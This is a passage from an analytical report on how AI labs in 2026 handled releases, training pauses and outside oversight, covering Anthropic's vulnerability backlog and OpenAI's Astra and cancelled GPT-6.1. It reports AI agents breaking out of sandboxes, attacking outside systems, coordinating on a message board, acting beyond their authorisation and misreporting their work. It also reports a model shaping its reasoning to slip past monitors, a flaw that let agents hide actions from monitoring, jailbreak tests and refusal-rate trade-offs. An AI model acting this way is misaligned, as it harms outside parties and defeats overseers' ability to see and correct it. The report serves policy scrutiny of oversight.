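| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Each month between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws and maintainers patched about 97. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

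The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Many of the flaws are minor, and Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch. The counts for the two dates also aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November count, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

But maintainers haven't heard about many other flaws yet. By November, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real, but a lack of staff slowed both the reviews and the reports. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

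Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had patches. The average presumably covers only those 75, and the flaws that take longest to fix won't count toward it until they're patched. Companies that own their code can move much faster. Business customers used an older Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to fix them.

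Some security experts distrusted Anthropic's figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The security company VulnCheck noticed that the public list lacked even the one flaw Anthropic had named at the launch.

Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can check against the details once these become public. By November, the list included the flaw that VulnCheck had missed and dozens of others. This answers part of the criticism, but outsiders still can't judge how serious most of the unpatched flaws are.

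### The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later, Anthropic released one. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the filters on hacking. (A US export control directive soon forced Anthropic to suspend both for a time.)

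Anthropic made up for uncertain safeguards by making them very broad. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the ability to complete the most dangerous requests. This design is sensible because a user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so Anthropic can use stricter filters.

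The evidence at launch was encouraging but incomplete. Participants in an outside bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message hacking requests, and it complied with none of them, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. But Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first test. Anthropic could have waited for AISI to finish. FAR.AI's results in July were also reassuring, but they arrived after the public had access.

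Anthropic said in April that it would release a model of this kind once its safeguards were strong enough. It did not make the release depend on how much software defenders had repaired. As of May 22, less than three weeks before the release, Anthropic knew of patches for only 97 of the open-source flaws it had reported.

### Who is left out, and what work the safeguards block

Anthropic's first partners were mostly large technology companies. Few partners came from power, water, healthcare or communications until June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The choice was reasonable, because Anthropic estimated that for most of these new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But only about 200 organisations had access or were due to get it, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and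 maintainers would need such tools.

Widening access also adds risk, because attackers could compromise the staff or accounts of any new partner, and contractors had already used Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic therefore requires partners to meet security standards before they get access, which may be hardest for small organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the same division in September, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners.

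Everyone else has to work with the public version's filters. Fable 5's classifiers interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most people never notice them, but a biologist who wants to use Fable 5 at work gets the older model for most questions.

Astra's safeguards have a similar effect on security work. Defenders often write a harmless demonstration attack to check that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. At launch, however, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that OpenAI acknowledged the downside for agencies and businesses trying to fix their systems.

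Outside tests in biology show the same trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that OpenAI's Astra refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for Sol, which roughly halved the share of harmful requests that got through. But Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. For a model that could help with a biological weapon, the extra mistaken refusals are probably worth it, as long as legitimate researchers can get vetted access quickly.

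### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have a similar model. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Project Glasswing began, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out sooner. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that by late May, GPT-5.5 was publicly available and close to Mythos Preview on most tests of exploiting flaws. The defenders' lead over the public was therefore less than seven weeks.

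The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. If a Glasswing partner had reported a flaw on the first day, the maintainer would have had until July 6, almost a month after Fable 5's release. Users would then have needed more time to install the patch. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixes, and models like Mythos Preview help them turn that knowledge into an attack much faster.

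Both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had safeguards, so their release did not immediately give attackers access to all of the models' capabilities. Releasing an open-weight model would be much worse, because anyone could download it and use it as freely as a thief who had stolen the weights.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and expected that some might release them without adequate safeguards. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027. If maintainers keep patching about 97 flaws a month, they will have fixed only about 680 of the 4,458 flaws in November's backlog by June 2027.

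Giving defenders early access was still clearly better than giving everyone access at once. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. But a longer head start would help volunteer maintainers only if they also had more people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic has begun shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and is working with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers deal with the reports. For the next model, a lab could arrange that help before it starts looking for flaws. It could also base its release date partly on how many of the most serious flaws have patches that people have installed.

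## Deciding whether to pause, restrict or go ahead

The release date is the last of several decisions a lab makes about a model. At every stage, the lab can stop, carry on as before, or carry on with restrictions. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused training in July, restricted work on Astra in August, released Astra in early September, paused training again less than three weeks later, and then cancelled its next model.

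### The options, and what should justify a looser one

The table runs from the strictest option to the loosest.

| Option | Example from 2026 | Evidence a lab should have before loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | OpenAI's pauses in July and September | The training environment withstands attacks by the lab's best models, and staff can stop a run quickly |
| Hold one large run | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, until August 28 | Smaller runs under the same controls produce no serious misbehaviour |
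| Restrict internal use | Astra, from August 7 | The model stays within its permissions on long, realistic tasks |
| Release to a few | Claude Mythos Preview, in April | Safeguards against misuse withstand skilled outsiders, and defenders have fixed the worst flaws |
| Release with limits | Claude Fable 5 in June, Astra in September | The dangerous abilities are widely available anyway, or better defences have made them much less harmful |

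A full release gives everyone the same access with no special limits. It suits a model well below the lab's thresholds but makes little sense for one like Astra.

Each step needs its own evidence. A high refusal rate is a reason to trust a model with customers, but it has no bearing on whether the model could escape from a training cluster. A lab should require much less evidence to tighten its controls than to loosen them, because it can restart a paused run but can't undo an attack on another company.

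Sometimes a lab can learn what it needs to know only by trying the looser option on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to find problems that no fixed set of tests would catch, as long as the first failures are small, but in July one of the first failures was the attack on Hugging Face.

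### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its models during training. It also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

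OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer because it first wanted to use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on August 28, more than five weeks after the shutdown. The delayed runs were for future versions of Astra, so this part of the pause did not directly delay the version OpenAI released six days later.

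The August 7 restrictions were separate and applied specifically to Astra. Any Astra work that did not meet the new security controls had to stop until OpenAI moved it to a safer environment, and safety and alignment research had priority for the move. On August 18, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to be moved.

OpenAI later published data on how this affected its research. In the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI acknowledges made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and the total fell by only about 2%.

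So the August restrictions changed which models OpenAI trained much more than how much it trained. That can still reduce the danger if the other models are less capable, but a less capable model can behave worse. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits infrastructure in more than half of the trials, and Astra never did. A lab that restricts one model should therefore check which models its researchers switch to. OpenAI did this to some extent by also requiring monitoring when models at Sol's level used tools in training or evaluations.

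A pause on one model is also weak evidence that a lab has slowed down, because idle chips are expensive and researchers will find another use for them. OpenAI reaches much the same conclusion and suggests that discussions of the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

### Whether 27 days was enough for Astra

OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical and released it 27 days later, on September 3, but its preparations had started before the announcement. It had been strengthening its safeguards against hacking with each launch since February and rebuilding its research environment since July 20. It also applied stricter controls as soon as it suspected that Astra was Critical.

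OpenAI could also argue that Astra was safer than the model it would replace. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, agents could discover a message board apparently used by other agents, much like the one in the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI, Sol tried to communicate in 84% of the runs where it found the board and took a specified unauthorised action in 52%. For Astra, the figures were 27% and zero. If customers switched from Sol to Astra, these risks would probably fall.

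OpenAI also limited the release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so they could fix their vulnerabilities, and only a handful of partners could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and can pause them if they seem to be exceeding their instructions.

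The first objection to the release is that OpenAI had not fixed the standard for sufficient safeguards in advance. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. Two weeks later, its leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a long summary of those safeguards, but outsiders can't tell from it what would have counted as insufficient.

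Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, as OpenAI disclosed on the day of the release. OpenAI tested how well its models could control their written reasoning by telling them, for example, to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something unrelated to the question. For reasoning of medium length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with this much control could keep a plan out of the text that a monitor reads.

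OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be confined to plans that need little thought. Most of the evidence also comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But monitoring was supposed to catch Astra if its training failed, and that safeguard got weaker just as the model became more dangerous. The monitor for customers also works alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it steps in, and it can't automatically pause some types of request that reach Astra through other companies' software.

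Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was particularly worried about "opaque recurrence", in which a model does part of its thinking in a form that people can't read. In *OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra then locked out paying users*, Scott cites this criticism and says Astra hides more of its thinking than any earlier model.

The strongest evidence of haste came from a study that AISI, the UK government's testing body, published on September 28. In it, Astra misbehaved more often than both Sol and GPT-5.5. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks at significantly higher rates. OpenAI had found nearly the opposite and had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both results could be right, since a model may behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. But customers had already been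 using Astra for 25 days when the study came out.

OpenAI had become somewhat more cautious by then. Six days after the release, it revised Astra's system card to make two points that readers had needed on release day. It stressed that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and it clarified how one of its main tests was related to Astra's training.

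OpenAI had commercial reasons to move quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Semafor describes the company as trying to regain the initiative, and OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. These pressures are a reason to want someone other than OpenAI to check the decision, though they don't prove that money decided the date.

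The safeguards against misuse were fairly good, with a much better refusal rate, extensive attempts to break them, and tight limits on the most dangerous uses. The evidence about Astra's own behaviour was weaker. Apollo Research had only three days for its tests, and AISI could not finish studying how well monitors could follow the model. Waiting a few more weeks for AISI would have cost OpenAI some sales, but it might have revealed the problem before customers had the model.

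The decision to restart the large training run on August 28 looks worse. Twenty-three days later, on September 20, a research model in training reached the internet through the DNS misconfiguration described earlier. OpenAI had tested its defences during the July pause, but the campaign in which its agents broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet came only after this escape. OpenAI could have run that campaign before the restart.

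### The second pause and the cancelled GPT-6.1

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. It covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The public learned of the pause only around September 25. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the news came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer. In one, its agents found developer keys for US Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

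The pause didn't extend to OpenAI's products. On September 22, two days into the pause, the company released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it introduced dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. These launches could be consistent with the pause, because a fault in a training cluster doesn't make a finished model more dangerous. But always-on agents give a model more time and opportunity to exceed its instructions, which was the behaviour OpenAI was investigating.

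On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1, the successor to Astra. The model had never been available to the public, although some headlines described the decision as a withdrawal.

The reasons concerned how the model behaved, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told AFP that GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models in some respects but fell short in two. It didn't reliably stay within its scope and authorisation, and it wasn't good enough at telling users what work it had done. The second problem makes the first more serious, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action if the agent gives a misleading account of it.

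This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes refuse to release a finished model because of how it behaves. But OpenAI gave up less revenue than it would have by holding back Astra, which it could still sell. Jain's explanation also covers only the release, and a model that exceeds its authority can do damage inside OpenAI too, where such models have been given access to code and infrastructure.

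### Why Anthropic kept Model 2 to itself

Anthropic decided not to release Model 2, the internal model it disclosed in August, but it did not give safety as the reason. It told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, for work by autonomous agents and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Because Anthropic kept Model 2 internal, the public could not misuse it, but insiders still could, and the model could also be stolen or take unauthorised actions.

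Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent hacking incidents. It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic was relying heavily on a model whose abilities it could no longer measure well. A lab in that position has good reason to restrict internal use until it has better tests, even if the model seems only slightly better than the last one.

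### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with public goals, regular Risk Reports and two narrow commitments to delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes its reasoning that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful developers would set the pace, and a careful lab that fell behind would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models.

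A pause reduces the danger from the lab's own models, so it makes the world less safe only if it increases the danger from everyone else's models by more. That is plausible for a pause of a year or more, after which the careful lab might no longer matter, but much less so for a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI stopped its main reinforcement learning work for two weeks in July, and by early September it had released a model that it considered better than Anthropic's best. Anthropic stopped most work on new product features for two to three months in the spring and released Fable 5 in June.

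The main objection to the change is that it removes the constraint when it is most needed. A promise to pause matters only when the lab would rather continue, and a lab will be most reluctant to pause when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic's remaining commitments apply only if it has a clear lead or if every competitor has strong safety measures. In a close race where at least one competitor lacks them, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

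In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were close enough that each could plausibly claim the best model, and FAR.AI had found that defeating Grok's safeguards cost $58 on average. Neither of Anthropic's conditions seems to have been met, so even a model that could automate research would probably not have triggered a firm commitment to delay.

An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios in August that if the other leading labs slowed down and Anthropic didn't, Anthropic would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. OpenAI could therefore use Anthropic's own argument and cite Anthropic as its reason not to pause. If every lab reasons this way, none pauses, including those that want to.

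There is still a case for the new policy. Under the old one, Anthropic had already narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it. A promise that a lab rewrites under pressure may be worse than no promise, because governments and the public might rely on it. If Anthropic honestly says it won't stop alone, they at least know that they need other protections.

Labs' promises have also been poor predictors of what they do. OpenAI paused twice under a framework that critics had said wasn't much of a commitment. Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to pause, but in August it said it had stopped some of its hacking tests and some high-risk training environments. It resumed most of the training after improving its monitoring and isolation, according to *OpenAI ən güclü süni intellekt modellərinin təlimini müvəqqəti dayandırıb* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report.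 Anthropic says its commitment to developing AI safely hasn't changed.

Both companies' leaders have called for the industry to slow down, and in June Anthropic called for a global pause. A company can make such a call and still refuse to stop alone. But a joint pause would need someone who could check that every lab was keeping to it.

### Who checks a lab's own judgement

Even a lab that estimates the danger correctly has an incentive to release too early, because it pays the full cost of a delay but only part of the cost of a disaster. Waiting another week is worth it if:

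`Δp × L > c`

Here `Δp` is how much a week of extra work would reduce the chance of severe harm, `L` is the size of the harm, and `c` is the cost of the week's delay. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the harm would be $200 billion and a week's delay costs the lab $500 million. For society, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.25 percentage points. If the lab would have to pay for only 5% of the damage, waiting would save it money only if the risk fell by more than 5 percentage points.

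The people best placed to correct this are inside the company. OpenAI's leadership approved Astra after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says this group can recommend anything from approving a model to demanding stronger protections. The board could have reversed the decision, but its directors depend on the company for most of their information. They also would have had to act quickly, because OpenAI released Astra two days after its final judgment of the model's hacking ability.

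Employees often know more than directors. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In November, Axios reported on employees' fears about the technology. Staff can warn their managers, refuse to do the work or resign, but none of these necessarily stops a training run. A lab could give staff more influence by letting any employee send the board a written objection before a release and requiring the board to answer.

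Outside reviewers have less to lose by criticising a release. METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on October 22.

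The review shows why outsiders are useful, since OpenAI was relying on that monitoring when it decided to train and release its models. But METR and Redwood could only report what they found. Neither they nor AISI could delay Astra. A lab could change this by agreeing in advance not to release a model until a named reviewer has finished testing it and checked the fixes. The reviewer would need a deadline, because a slow review could otherwise block the release indefinitely.

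### What governments can stop

The US government has shown that it can interrupt a release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

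Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied but objected to the process, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives July 9 as the planned launch date.

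OpenAI could refuse a request more easily than an order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The arrangement's weakness is that nobody outside it knows the standard. In August, companies still had basic questions about how long a review would take, who would see the models, and what would count as a national risk. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The administration may use a secret standard to stop a dangerous model, but it could also use one to stop a safe model for political reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

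The framework also covers release. When OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August, it voluntarily told the White House. In September, Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers with China but said that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Senator Chris Van Hollen had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing Astra. On September 29, he was still waiting for answers to key questions, and he argued that without mandatory testing standards the public was just trusting the companies. His statement was reposted by lamplighter (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*.

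The European Commission has clearer legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the EU could keep a finished model out of Europe but do little about a model that attacks European companies during training.

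California's SB 53 applies to what a lab does before release, but only by holding the lab to its own promises. The maximum fine of $1 million is small next to the cost of delaying a major model. The law also gives labs a reason to promise less. If Anthropic had left its old commitment to pause in place and then broken it, it might have been liable, but it is much harder to prove that a company failed to "strongly consider" something.

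*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major bills from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside the labs, making developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

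| Check | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's leadership and board | Yes | Yes |
| Outside reviewers and staff | No, but they can warn | No, but they can warn |
| US voluntary framework | No | It can delay one if the lab cooperates |
| US export controls | The government has not used them for this | Yes, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful, because of the research exemption | Yes, within the European market |
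| California's SB 53 | Only by fining a lab that breaks its own framework | Only by fining a lab that breaks its own framework |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Its approval requirement applies to release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Possibly, by limiting the growth of capabilities | Yes |

Liability would also make a lab more willing to wait. If OpenAI had to pay for all the damage its models did to other companies, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from five percentage points to 0.25, and the lab would have the same reason to delay as everyone else. Liability works only up to the point where the damage would bankrupt the lab, so it suits incidents like the Hugging Face attack better than catastrophes.

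None of the bills is law, and each would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI models can complete would increase 32-fold in that time.
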